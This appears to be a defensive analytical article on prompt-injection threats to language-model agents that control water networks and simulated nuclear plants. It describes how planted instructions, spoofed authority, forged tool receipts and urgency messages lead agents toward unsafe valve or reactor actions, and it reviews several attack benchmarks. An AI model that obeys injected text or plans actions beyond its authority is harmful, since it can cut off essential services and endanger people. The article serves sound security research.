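# Threat model for language-model interfaces to mission-critical systems

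## How language models are connected to critical systems, and what a threat model must state

A language-model interface is a language model that turns requests and other text into answers, proposals or commands for another system. That system is mission-critical if its failure or misuse can cause injury, major damage or the loss of an essential service, as with a power grid or a water network. A threat model states what the owner wants to protect, who may attack it, what the attackers can do and know, which components the owner trusts, and what the threat model leaves out. A language model makes a threat model harder to write because the language model takes in text from many writers and may act on any of it.

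Water supply already offers examples. Veolia, which runs water, waste and energy plants around the world, has connected a Mistral AI model to its own data. Mistral AI's *Veolia is enhancing operational efficiency and transparency with AI* (2026) describes staff who "co-pilot" plants through conversation, and Veolia calls this a dialogue with its industrial facilities. Both companies' accounts are promotional, and the benefits they list, such as better access to knowledge, do not require the model to control any equipment. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Athamneh, 2026) proposes a design for the network of Amman, Jordan, that includes a language-model agent (a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions) to interpret operating guidelines and execute control functions. The proof of concept covers a zone of 1,164 pipe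 junctions and produces anomaly alerts and written health reports in under two minutes. *WaterAdmin* (2026) argues instead that language models should do the high-level planning while a specialised optimiser sets the pumps and valves.

Governments advise more caution. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The guidance uses the Purdue model, a standard division of an industrial site into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data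 exported from the plant. According to CISA, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### One request, from operator to valve

In an invented example, a water utility's control room has a language-model assistant that reads work orders, sensor summaries and operating procedures and can propose valve commands. A crew has to replace a leaking joint on a main that feeds a hospital. Valve 12 shuts that main off, and valve 7 opens a second feed. The approved procedure is to open valve 7, wait until the pressure at the hospital is steady, and only then close valve 12.

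The operator types a request to prepare the isolation for tonight's repair. Ordinary software then assembles the prompt, the full text the model will process. It starts with the system instructions, in which the developer has set out the assistant's role and tools, and adds the operator's message. A retriever, which searches stored text for passages relevant to the request, adds the work order, the isolation procedure and the latest summary of pressures and flows. The software also includes a record of any steps the assistant has already taken in this task.

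From all this the model generates a plan and then a tool call. A tool is a function the model can call by generating text in a fixed format, with the function's name and its arguments. Here the function proposes a valve command, and the arguments are the valve number, the position and the time. The call goes to an external gate, which is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action. The utility uses a simple gate, which checks that the valve exists, that the position is within range and that the operator on shift has authority over that valve. The operator reads the proposal and approves it, the supervisory system passes the command to a controller beside the valve, and the controller runs the motor. Sensors register the change in pressure, and the next summary adds it to the prompt.

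*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey that organizes a field's findings, describes the same cycle for agents in general. The agent plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates the state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The model is only one part of this cycle, so *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) also counts the user interface, the databases and the modules that process input and output as parts of the language-model system, and calls for security assessments to cover their flaws too.

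On the Purdue scale, the request begins in the business network and ends at level 0. CISA recommends "push-based" designs, in which the plant's network sends data out without giving the AI system persistent access to it. The utility's sensor summaries fit that advice, but its valve proposals travel into the plant's network. The operator who approves them is the human in the loop that CISA wants wherever AI takes active control.

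### Why prompt injection works

Suppose the contractor who wrote the work order added a sentence to the notes on the joint telling the assistant to close valve 12 at once. The contractor has no authority over valves, but the assistant may still propose closing it. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text written by an attacker as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker sends the text as user input and indirect when the text arrives in other content, such as this work order.

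Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model processes them as a single sequence. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the usual way to build a prompt, with a template that mixes the developer's trusted text with untrusted values filled in at run time. The boundary between the two is only text, and the model has to infer which parts have authority.

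Developers wrap each part of a model's input in tags that mark its role, such as system, user or tool output, to help the model tell the parts apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much these tags affect the model's internal representation of role. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect. When the researchers then wrapped real user messages in tool tags, the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% across four models. That probability should have been near zero if the tags determined the internal representation, so the models represent text that sounds like a user as user text, whatever its tag.

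To test whether this confusion causes attacks to succeed, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page. They kept the malicious command fixed and varied the text around it, which sometimes stated that the command came from the user. The success rate was 2% where the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% where it registered most strongly. In a separate test on harmful chat requests, they forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning. Rewriting that text in a different style, while keeping its argument, cut the share of attempts in which the model complied from 61% to 10%.

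This is good evidence for the mechanism, but much weaker evidence of how often an attack on a plant would succeed, because the agents used web pages and a command line and the classifiers covered only four mid-sized models.

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, give a notation that makes the difference between direct and indirect injection exact. Slightly simplified, the agent's action at any step is

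T = A(S, U, H, C)

where A is the agent, S the system instructions, U the user's request, H the record of earlier tool calls and their results, and C the retrieved context. T is either nothing or a tool call, which consists of a function and its arguments. For the first step of the repair it should be the valve-command function with the arguments "valve 7, open, 22:00".

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and adds malicious text to U. At the utility, this could be someone who sits down at an operator's unattended terminal. In indirect injection, the user is honest and the attacker adds the text to C, as the contractor did. Ying and colleagues assume that in both cases the attacker does not change A, S or the tools.

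The attack is also hard to spot afterwards. T carries no record of the argument that produced it, so a gate that inspects only the tool call cannot distinguish an operator's wish from a contractor's. The call may even use the right function with a wrong value. Ying and colleagues describe an injection that sends an email the user asked for to a different recipient; the equivalent at the utility is a proposal with the number 12 where 7 should be. Once a bad step has gone through, its result is in H and can affect later steps even when C no longer contains the attacker's sentence.

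Ying and colleagues found that agents can often recognise a prompt injection when asked about it, yet still act on it during a task. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model can learn what familiar attacks look like without tracking where each piece of text came from. Recognising familiar attacks is little help against new phrasing.

### The first publications

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied direct attacks on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. It distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model print a chosen text instead of doing its task, from prompt leaking, in which the model reveals the application's own instructions. Across 35 application prompts, short handwritten inputs had success rates of 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. The most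 capable of the five GPT-3 versions tested was also the easiest to hijack. These figures are now out of date, but the two goals are still used to classify attacks.

Perez and Ribeiro had assumed that the attacker types into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption and introduced indirect injection, which they demonstrated on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. They described several ways to deliver the attack, such as leaving text where a retriever will find it, sending it in (by email, for example) or tricking the user into pasting it. The utility is exposed to all of these through a supplier's online manual, a contractor's work order and a message that the operator copies into the chat. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and warned that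 models placed in front of infrastructure are vulnerable gatekeepers.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, though people often conflate them. A jailbreak induces a model to violate its safety policies, whereas an injection gets the model to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. An injection may aim at a jailbreak, but it need not. The difference matters at the utility because "Close valve 12" violates no content policy, so a model that reliably refuses to help with poisons may still propose that command.

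### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programmers have known about a similar-looking flaw for nearly 30 years. It occurs when a website inserts text from a visitor's form into a query in SQL, the language of many databases. If the text contains a fragment of SQL, the database may run it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, which sends the query and the visitor's values separately so the database engine cannot interpret a value as an instruction.

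*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a fix such as the parameterised query can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish instructions from data. Filters that look for injections, training that favours genuine instructions and markers around untrusted text all try to add that distinction from outside. They may make attacks harder, but a developer who treats any of them as equivalent to a parameterised query will trust the system too much.

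David C prefers the older idea of the confused deputy, a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges coerces into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should therefore limit the harm that confusion can cause, mainly with deterministic safeguards outside the model. His test is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the tools. For the utility, that means asking what the contractor could do if he could call the valve function himself.

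He also relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would severely restrict the utility's assistant. The assistant would lose its valve function as soon as it opened the contractor's work order, the document that makes the valve command necessary. The utility would have to let staff retype the relevant facts into its own form, or do without the assistant's proposals.

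David C writes only that there is "a good chance" no cure will come. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to how models represent roles, and leave open whether better design or training could produce clean boundaries. If it could, the analogy with SQL would become somewhat more convincing. Models available today lack such boundaries, so the advice to put the safeguards outside the model still applies to an operator who has to decide now.

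### A threat model for the utility

A threat model should first list the assets. Dehghantanha lists sensitive data, credentials, the computers that run the agent, and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. That list suits office and cloud software, but a water utility has to put physical assets first: supply at a safe pressure, water that is fit to drink, pipes that a sudden valve movement can burst, and the crews who work in trenches. It should also list documents. CISA points out that network diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences stay useful to attackers for a long time, so an attack that only extracts the utility's procedures still does damage.

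Next come the adversaries and their ways in. Dehghantanha distinguishes five classes, and each has a plausible counterpart at the utility.

| Adversary class | At the invented utility | Way in | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker without privileges | A resident, if the utility also lets the assistant answer a public fault-report chat | User message | U |
| Malicious content provider | The contractor | Work order | C |
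| Supply-chain attacker | Someone who tampers with an update to the valve plug-in | Installed software | The tools, or A itself |
| Insider or developer | An engineer who can edit the system instructions or the stored procedures | Configuration and document store | S or C |
| Compromised service | An intruder in the account of the company that supplies the sensor summaries | Monitoring feed | C |

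The last column shows how much a prompt-injection experiment can cover. If an experiment alters only U and C, the utility can learn something from it about the resident, the contractor and the intruder in the monitoring feed, but little about an engineer who rewrites S and nothing about a corrupted plug-in.

Dehghantanha's survey places one critical trust boundary where outside content enters the prompt and another where the model's output meets the software that executes it. It treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose every output needs validation. To measure how well the boundaries hold, the survey proposes the privilege-escalation distance, which is the number of steps on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action in a graph of the system's stages. At the utility, the path runs from the work order to the prompt, the tool call, the gate, the operator's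 approval and the valve command, a distance of five. Without the gate and the approval, it would be three. The measure is useful for finding shortcuts, but by default it gives every step the same weight, so an operator who approves everything adds as much distance as a strict interlock.

A threat model needs a separate entry for the attacker's knowledge. Most studies assume black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send inputs and see some outputs but not the model's weights or internal state. The contractor fits this description, though he may well know the valve numbers from site drawings. Natanzi and Tang distinguish a person who merely sends prompts from an adaptive adversary who submits many and improves them based on the responses. The resident at the public chat could make a hundred attempts in an evening, while the contractor files perhaps one work order a week and learns little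 from each. Because attackers usually have to refine their text, David C recommends that operators log failed tool calls and treat them as a possible early sign of an attack.

Deciding which components to trust is harder than it looks. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Dehghantanha's survey includes the model's weights and system prompt, the software that executes and checks tool calls, the store of credentials, and the pipeline that indexes the organisation's own documents. Yet it also tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. These statements are consistent if trusting the weights means only assuming that nobody has tampered with them, since a model with untampered weights can still follow malicious instructions. Still, a reader could easily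 take the list to mean that the model's judgement is reliable.

Suppose the utility claims that no proposal from the assistant can cut off the hospital. Its present gate checks one command at a time and has no information about the hospital, so the claim depends on the operator's attention, which makes the operator part of the trusted computing base. A better gate would check every valve command when it is due to take effect and refuse any that would leave the hospital without an open feed. For example, it would refuse to close either valve 7 or valve 12 while the other is closed. The claim would then depend on that rule, the gate's map of the pipes, the valve position readings and the controllers, but not on what the model proposes. The document store needs similar care, because indexing contractors' work orders with the approved procedures lets untrusted writers add material to the trusted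 base.

A threat model must also list what it excludes. Dehghantanha leaves out the compromise of closed model providers, while acknowledging it as a systemic risk, and considers insiders mostly as a source of honest mistakes. The utility might exclude attacks on its model supplier, hardware faults in the controllers and intruders who have already taken over the control network, giving a reason for each. An excluded attack is outside the threat model's scope but may still be likely.

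### Harm through permitted actions

The attacks described so far aim for a command that someone could recognise as wrong. Two other kinds of failure can pass a gate that checks each command separately.

Reasoning-based escalation occurs when the model's own planning leads it to use more authority than it was given for the task, often through steps that are each permitted. For example, if the utility's assistant is asked to raise the pressure at the hospital, it might propose closing valves across several districts that the request never mentioned. The operator on shift is allowed to move each of those valves, so each step would be permitted.

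Procedure abuse means causing harm by getting an approved procedure used in the wrong situation, altered, reordered, or carried out without a safeguard. For example, if the assistant proposes closing valve 12 before opening valve 7, following that order cuts off the hospital's water, even though both commands belong to the approved procedure.

Papers use different terms for these problems, and the terms do not correspond exactly. Dehghantanha uses "privilege escalation" for an attacker exploiting the agent's privileges, and "cross-tool pivot" for a chain of tool uses that each look benign in isolation. The survey also cites "Excessive Agency", a label from the software-security project OWASP for harm that too much autonomy or permission makes worse. Natanzi and Tang use "agency control" for the property that fails, which a system has when the model cannot exceed the user's intent, its tool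 privileges or the organisation's policy. CISA lists "safety-process bypasses", which overlap with procedure abuse, among the risks of AI in operational technology. Several of these terms apply only when there is an attacker, whereas reasoning-based escalation can also occur when a model responding to an honest request plans actions that exceed its authority.

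## Attacks by message on a simulated nuclear control room

An attacker who can keep sending messages, and who learns something about the effect of each before writing the next, has a better chance than the contractor at the water utility, who had one sentence in one work order. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) set attackers of this kind against teams of language models running a simulated nuclear power plant, to test whether messages alone could drive a team to an unsafe state. In the first of two experiments, the attackers succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against one model and 37.5% against another.

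The simulation gives language models much more authority than the nuclear industry's current projects do. In November 2026, for example, *원전 업무에도 AI 에이전트 심는다…네이버클라우드, 한수원과 맞손* (한, 2026) reported that the technology company Naver Cloud will help staff at South Korea's nuclear operator build AI agents for their own work.

### The plant, the crew and the rules

The plant is a text-based program that tracks 14 quantities, such as the coolant's pressure and its temperature as it leaves the core. At each clock tick, the program updates these quantities by fixed rules and then works out whether each of six critical safety functions is intact, degraded or lost. The functions are control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, a working heat sink, an intact coolant system, an intact containment and control of radioactivity. The run ends as soon as any function is lost.

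Five agents run the plant. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator looks after the reactor and its coolant, the turbine operator looks after the steam side, and the auxiliary operator does minor tasks in the field. The safety technical advisor reviews the others' decisions. The same language model plays every role in each run, so each result comes from a team of identical models.

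A fixed table, rather than the agents, assigns each action a severity class based on the type of action, whether the equipment is safety equipment, and whether the plant is in normal, abnormal or emergency mode. A minor adjustment to safety equipment, for instance, is class L2 in normal operation, L3 in abnormal operation and L4 in an emergency. Actions in the lower classes take effect at once, while those in higher classes need approval from a mock console, a rule-based program that stands in for a human supervisor. The table marks some actions as always denied, including bypassing a safety system, silencing any of 12 protected alarms and rewriting a procedure document.

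Together, the table and the console form an external gate. It improves on the water utility's gate by accounting for the plant's mode, but it does not predict what an action will do. If the gate works correctly, as Lee and colleagues assume, an attacker cannot simply have the crew switch off a safety system. The attacker has to endanger the plant through actions the gate allows, or persuade the crew not to take a necessary action.

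### Four channels and ten turns

The attacker can send messages to the crew through four channels. On the first, the attacker is an outsider who can send regulatory notices, public inquiries and work requests. On the second, the attacker poses as a manager or maintenance worker. The third carries a supplier's advisories and draft procedure changes. The fourth carries the output of an auxiliary AI agent that the attacker has compromised and the crew may consult. The attacker can only send messages, and cannot touch the plant, read the crew's system instructions or join the crew's internal conversation. The attacker does not know the valid signatures for each channel but may try to forge them.

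A session lasts up to ten turns. After each message, the attacker receives a summary showing which layer, if any, blocked the message, which agents responded and with what type of message, and an excerpt of up to 80 characters. The summary also includes the plant's mode, the number of active alarms and whether the message disturbed any safety function. Both experiments used this black-box access rather than the simulator's white-box mode. This is still quite a lot of feedback for an outsider. An attacker who learns that the signature check stopped a message can try another channel, and one who sees the beginning of an operator's objection can answer it.

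In the experiments, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the attacks. It chose from a catalogue of strategies and wrote one message per turn.

It is unclear how much the extra turns contributed. Almost all losses came within the first three turns, and Lee and colleagues report no results from the one-message mode they built. Tests of ordinary chat suggest that persistence helps attackers a lot. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the success rate rises from 2.74% with a single message to 24.68% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures do not transfer to the control room, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, declines to compare even published multi-turn rates with each other, because studies differ in their turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

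A large test on payments gives a reason to examine attack techniques individually. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 human-written attacks from a prize contest against the payment agent of a simulated bank. Each attack was sent to 14 models, once as the attacker's last message alone and once as the full sequence of messages. Where the bank's policy restricted who could receive money, the last messages alone produced 10 forbidden transfers and the full sequences produced 130, in roughly equal numbers of trials. But 111 of the 130 came from one technique, in which the attacker's message included a forged receipt stating that the bank's own tool had already verified the recipient. Excluding that technique, the last messages alone produced 9 forbidden transfers and the full sequences produced 19.

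This attacker puts text into the user's request (U) that looks like part of the record of earlier tool calls (H). The equivalent in a control room would be a message claiming that another operator has already checked the pressure.

### Counting lost safety functions

Most jailbreak tests use a second language model to judge whether the output is harmful. These judges make many mistakes, which can change the conclusion. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an attack that had the best reported success rate but fell to last place after a correction for false alarms. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a small study of seven models, the ranking changed with the judge. Uchibeke checked two judges against the bank's record of executed transfers, and one of them missed 35.6% of the confirmed forbidden transfers.

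Judging text poses a further problem in a control room, because a harmful command can look ordinary and an alarming reply may change nothing in the plant. Lee and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the simulator registers the loss of a safety function. They log every message and change of state, so they can trace the loss to a particular turn. They use a judge only to help find which turns went wrong.

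Even a measure of this kind depends on what counts as a success. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether forged notices could get AI file managers to delete files, and scored the same 14,294 trials under three rules. The average success rate was 1.21% if the command had to contain the protected folder's path, 12.9% if deleting a parent folder also counted, and 20.2% if any deletion did. The control-room experiments use a strict rule, since a function that is only degraded does not count.

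The more serious difficulty is that a crew can lose a plant without an attacker. Lee and colleagues treat unprovoked failures as a separate category but give no rate for them. Other simulations suggest that the rate may be well above zero. In *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, agents that were not under attack completed on average only 66% of a standard reactor shutdown and restart when working alone, and 78% in a team with three roles. *OperAItor* (2026) describes an agent that responded to a leaking drum in a simulated chemical plant by lowering its target liquid level. The drum drained faster, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes when no agent intervened. Unless the same nuclear crews are also run without attacks, nobody can tell how much of the 23.7% or the 37.5% the attackers caused.

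### Fresh attacks on two models

The first experiment tested newly written attacks on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It varied three conditions. The plant started either in steady operation or with a small leak of reactor coolant about to begin. The ten optional guardrails, which are extra checks on messages and actions, were either all off or all on. The advisor was either absent or able to advise but not veto. Each model was tested in 574 valid sessions, about 72 for each of the eight combinations of conditions. The table shows the attack success rates.

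| Starting condition | Guardrails | Advisor | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Off | Absent | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Steady | Off | Present | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Steady | On | Absent | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Steady | On | Present | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Leak | Off | Absent | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Leak | Off | Present | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Leak | On | Absent | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| Leak | On | Present | 29.2% | 33.3% |
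| All sessions | | | 23.7% | 37.5% |

The fixed table of action classes and the mock console stayed on throughout, so some defences remained even in the "off" runs. Haiku did worse than GPT-5.4 mini in seven of the eight combinations. The 95% confidence intervals for their overall rates do not overlap (20.4% to 27.3% for GPT-5.4 mini and 33.7% to 41.4% for Haiku).

### The same 149 sessions against four models

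In the first experiment each model faced different messages, so one may have received harder ones by chance. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they took 149 recorded sessions and sent the same messages, in the same order, to the first two models and two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B. Haiku now did best, losing a safety function in 8.7% of sessions. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen each lost one in 11.4%, and Gemma in 12.1%.

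Haiku lost 13 sessions and GPT-5.4 mini lost 17, a gap that could easily be chance, so the results don't establish that Haiku is the most robust of the four models. There was little difference among the models in the replay, but a clear difference between two of them in the first experiment.

There is also good reason to expect a replay to shrink or reverse the gap. In a fresh session, the attacker adapts each message to what the crew has just done, whereas replayed messages were tailored to the crew in the original session. A model that is mainly vulnerable to tailored pressure will therefore look much better in a replay, and Haiku's results fit that description. Gradual escalation, which builds trust before making the real request, succeeded against Haiku in 50.3% of fresh sessions and 12.2% of replayed ones.

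Lee and colleagues also kept only sessions with at least three attacker turns. Since a run stops when a safety function is lost, this rule would exclude any attack that originally succeeded in one or two turns. They acknowledge that they generated some of the attacks against a "seed" model, so the collection may reflect that model's particular weaknesses. They do not name the model, but the evidence fits GPT-5.4 mini. The 149 sessions include none from steady operation with both guardrails and advisor, because every recorded session in that combination had scored as a clear failure for the attacker. GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4% of such sessions, while Haiku lost 43.1%. If GPT-5.4 mini was the seed, the replay used attacks fitted to it and left out the conditions in which Haiku did worst by comparison.

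The fresh attacks are the better guide for an operator choosing a model, because a real attacker would adapt to the target system. The replay is more useful for checking whether different models fail on the same messages.

### Authority, escalation, urgency and procedures

The next table gives attack success rates by strategy. Its last row gives the rate for a narrower goal within these strategies. The two experiments should be read separately.

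| Strategy | Fresh: GPT-5.4 mini | Fresh: Haiku 4.5 | Replay: GPT-5.4 mini | Replay: Haiku 4.5 | Replay: Gemma 4 | Replay: Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 37.8% | 54.2% | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 50.3% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Extracting hidden instructions | 9.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
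| Emergency procedure cited out of context | 14.1% | 15.9% | 10.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |

Authority spoofing, in which the attacker poses as a manager, regulator or supplier, worked best in the fresh attacks. Human crews have a related weakness. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists suppressed dissent and errors that spread through authority among the causes of team failure in nuclear control rooms. A team of language models reproduces the chain of command, so an attacker who convincingly impersonates someone at the top has a large advantage.

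Yet a model's response to false authority depends heavily on the set-up. In Leong's file-deletion tests, Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the forged notices. Leong also tested a casual request from a colleague who claimed no rank but said the folder held old scratch files. All ten models in that test carried out the request at least some of the time, and six did so more often than they obeyed the forged authority. Deleting old files on request is not necessarily wrong, but the result suggests that giving a plausible reason can help an attacker as much as claiming authority.

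Urgency came third in the fresh attacks, but in the replay it was the most successful strategy against Gemma and Qwen. A message about a deadline needs less adjustment to the crew's replies than a slow build-up of trust, which may be why urgency remained more effective when replayed against these two models.

The last row shows procedure abuse, in which the attacker cites a genuine type of emergency procedure in a situation it was not written for. GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku were almost equally vulnerable in the fresh attacks, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends more on how the simulator's procedures work than on how compliant the model is. The replayed figures come from only 19 sessions, with two losses for GPT-5.4 mini, one each for Haiku and Gemma, and none for Qwen.

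These rates measure how often the plant lost a safety function while the attacker pursued a given goal, not how often the attacker achieved it. For example, Haiku's plant lost a function in 42.2% of fresh sessions in which attackers tried to get protected alarms silenced. The fixed table denies every such request, so something else must have gone wrong. Lee and colleagues read the low rates in the row on hidden instructions as a sign that the crew's instructions are well protected, but the measure would not detect a crew that revealed all its instructions without disturbing the reactor.

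### Why the guardrails helped one model

The ten guardrails include a signature check, requirements that two agents agree on serious actions and that actions cite a procedure, and a limit on the number of messages per sender. Averaged over the other conditions, turning the guardrails on lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1% to 20.2% but raised it slightly against Haiku, from 36.4% to 38.5%.

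Lee and colleagues think it plausible that the guardrails missed harmful decisions because Haiku more often put them into ordinary prose. The guardrails act on structured output, such as action requests, procedure citations and escalations, and did not recognise the prose. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Prose alone cannot move a control, so some agent must still have acted on it or failed to act because of it. If an agent acted, its action should have passed through the same checks. Supporting the explanation would require a count of how each loss came about, which the results do not include.

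The evidence about the advisor is more direct. In the logs, the advisor played by Haiku approved many authority-spoofing requests that the advisor played by GPT-5.4 mini vetoed. Since the advisor and the crew are the same model, a message that fools the crew has a good chance of fooling the advisor too. An advisor that shares the crew's model should not be part of the trusted computing base.

The headline claim that a defence can help one model and hurt another is stronger than the individual combinations support. The guardrails lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate in three of four comparisons and raised it in one. For Haiku, they lowered the rate in one comparison, left it unchanged in one and raised it in two. The advisor appears to harm Haiku in steady operation with guardrails on, but it lowered Haiku's rate in the other three comparisons.

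Chance could account for much of this. With 72 sessions in each group, the difference between two rates near one third has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so Haiku's largest increase, 9.8 points, is weak evidence of harm. GPT-5.4 mini's fall from 18.1% to 1.4% in steady operation with the advisor present is much too large to attribute to chance. We can reasonably conclude that the guardrails gave GPT-5.4 mini substantial protection in at least one setting and that Haiku got no comparable benefit there.

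This matters to a buyer because a supplier's figure for how well its guardrails work may apply only to the model the supplier tested. Studies outside control rooms have also found that defences work differently on different models. Leong found that defences written into the prompt worked on some models and failed on others, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that a paraphrasing-based defence had very different effects on the two models it covered.

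A check that ignores the model's wording avoids this dependence, but only if someone can specify exactly what to forbid. The gate in Uchibeke's bank compares the recipient of each payment with a list. At the levels with restricted recipients, 140 of 76,842 trials without the gate ended in a forbidden transfer, and none of 69,297 trials with it did, while more than 25,000 permitted payments went through. Uchibeke's company makes the gate, but a correctly programmed list should produce this result. A reactor has no equally simple list, because reducing coolant flow can be safe or unsafe depending on the state of the rest of the plant.

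### Would a panel of different models be safe?

Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one of the four models and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues say the models' failures hardly overlapped. They infer that a panel requiring all four models to allow an action would have stopped all 50 attacks.

The published counts are enough to check how unusual this pattern is. The third column shows the results expected if each model failed independently at its own observed rate.

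| Models defeated by a session | Sessions observed | Sessions expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 94 |
| One | 37 | 46 |
| Two | 11 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | 1 |
| Four | 0 | 0 |

The overlap is about what chance would produce, or slightly more. If four models each fail independently about one time in ten, all four should fail together about once in 7,000 sessions, so seeing no joint failures in 149 sessions was almost certain. We can therefore infer little from that result about whether the models have different weaknesses. It is compatible with a true joint failure rate of up to about 2%, even for attacks drawn from the same collection.

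A panel would still be very useful if its models failed independently. But the attacks in the replay were not written to defeat four models at once, and an attacker who knows about the panel will look for messages that can. Such messages are probably more common than the replay suggests. In Uchibeke's full-sequence trials, 73 attacks obtained a forbidden transfer from at least one model, and 40 of them did so from two or more. If the 130 successes had fallen at random across the attacks, only about three attacks would have defeated more than one model. Uchibeke stresses that no attack defeated more than five of the 14 models, which would reassure the owner of a large panel. However, a single technique, the forged receipt, worked on seven models across the trials.

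Other work finds shared weaknesses. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped which kinds of prompt produce bad behaviour in five models, including Haiku 4.5, and found some that worked on all five. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering test questions choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. The correlation was stronger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If this holds for attacks, panels may become less diverse as their members improve.

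Choosing models that seem different may not reduce shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that diversity has to be defined by the property it is supposed to protect. Models whose outputs differed more on one general measure had slightly more shared failure. A nuclear operator would therefore have to test directly whether the same control-room attacks succeed against the candidate models.

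*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) did test committees against an adaptive attack, though on general prompts. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable single model. Mixed committees of five to seven models cut that rate by 47 to 55 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded roughly 19% to 27% of the time.

The replay also differs from the panel that Lee and colleagues imagine, because the four crews ran four separate plants and nobody asked the four models to vote on the same action. A model that kept its own plant safe might still have approved the action that ruined another model's plant.

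A unanimity rule also makes it easier to block necessary actions. During a coolant leak, the crew has to authorise safety injection, which pumps water into the reactor, and an attacker could prevent that by misleading only one member of the panel. Errors would block actions even without an attacker. If each of the four models wrongly refused 5% of necessary actions, independently of the others, the panel would block 18.5% of them. Requiring two refusals to block an action would lower that figure to 1.4%, but the two replayed sessions that defeated three models would get through, treating each session as a vote. The better rule depends on whether a wrong action or a missing one does more damage, which changes with the state of the plant.

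Lee and colleagues call their result an upper bound and mention delay, cost, disagreements and attackers who target the weakest member. The inference therefore supports building a real panel and attacking it, but not yet trusting it.

### The limits of the simulation and the newer models

The simulator is a simplified text model built from public regulatory documents, so the results concern how a team of agents handles hostile messages and provide very little information about reactor physics. The mock console follows rules and cannot become tired, suspicious or curious as a human supervisor can. The experiments covered two of the simulator's four starting conditions, leaving out the station blackout and the ruptured steam-generator tube. Each model ran with a single random seed, and Lee and colleagues advise repeating the most striking comparisons before relying on them.

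The four models were also fairly small, and newer ones outperform them. No one appears to have published a rerun on current models. *NRT-Bench* announces the release of the simulator and the attacks in its abstract, but its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had no linked dataset on 23 July 2026.

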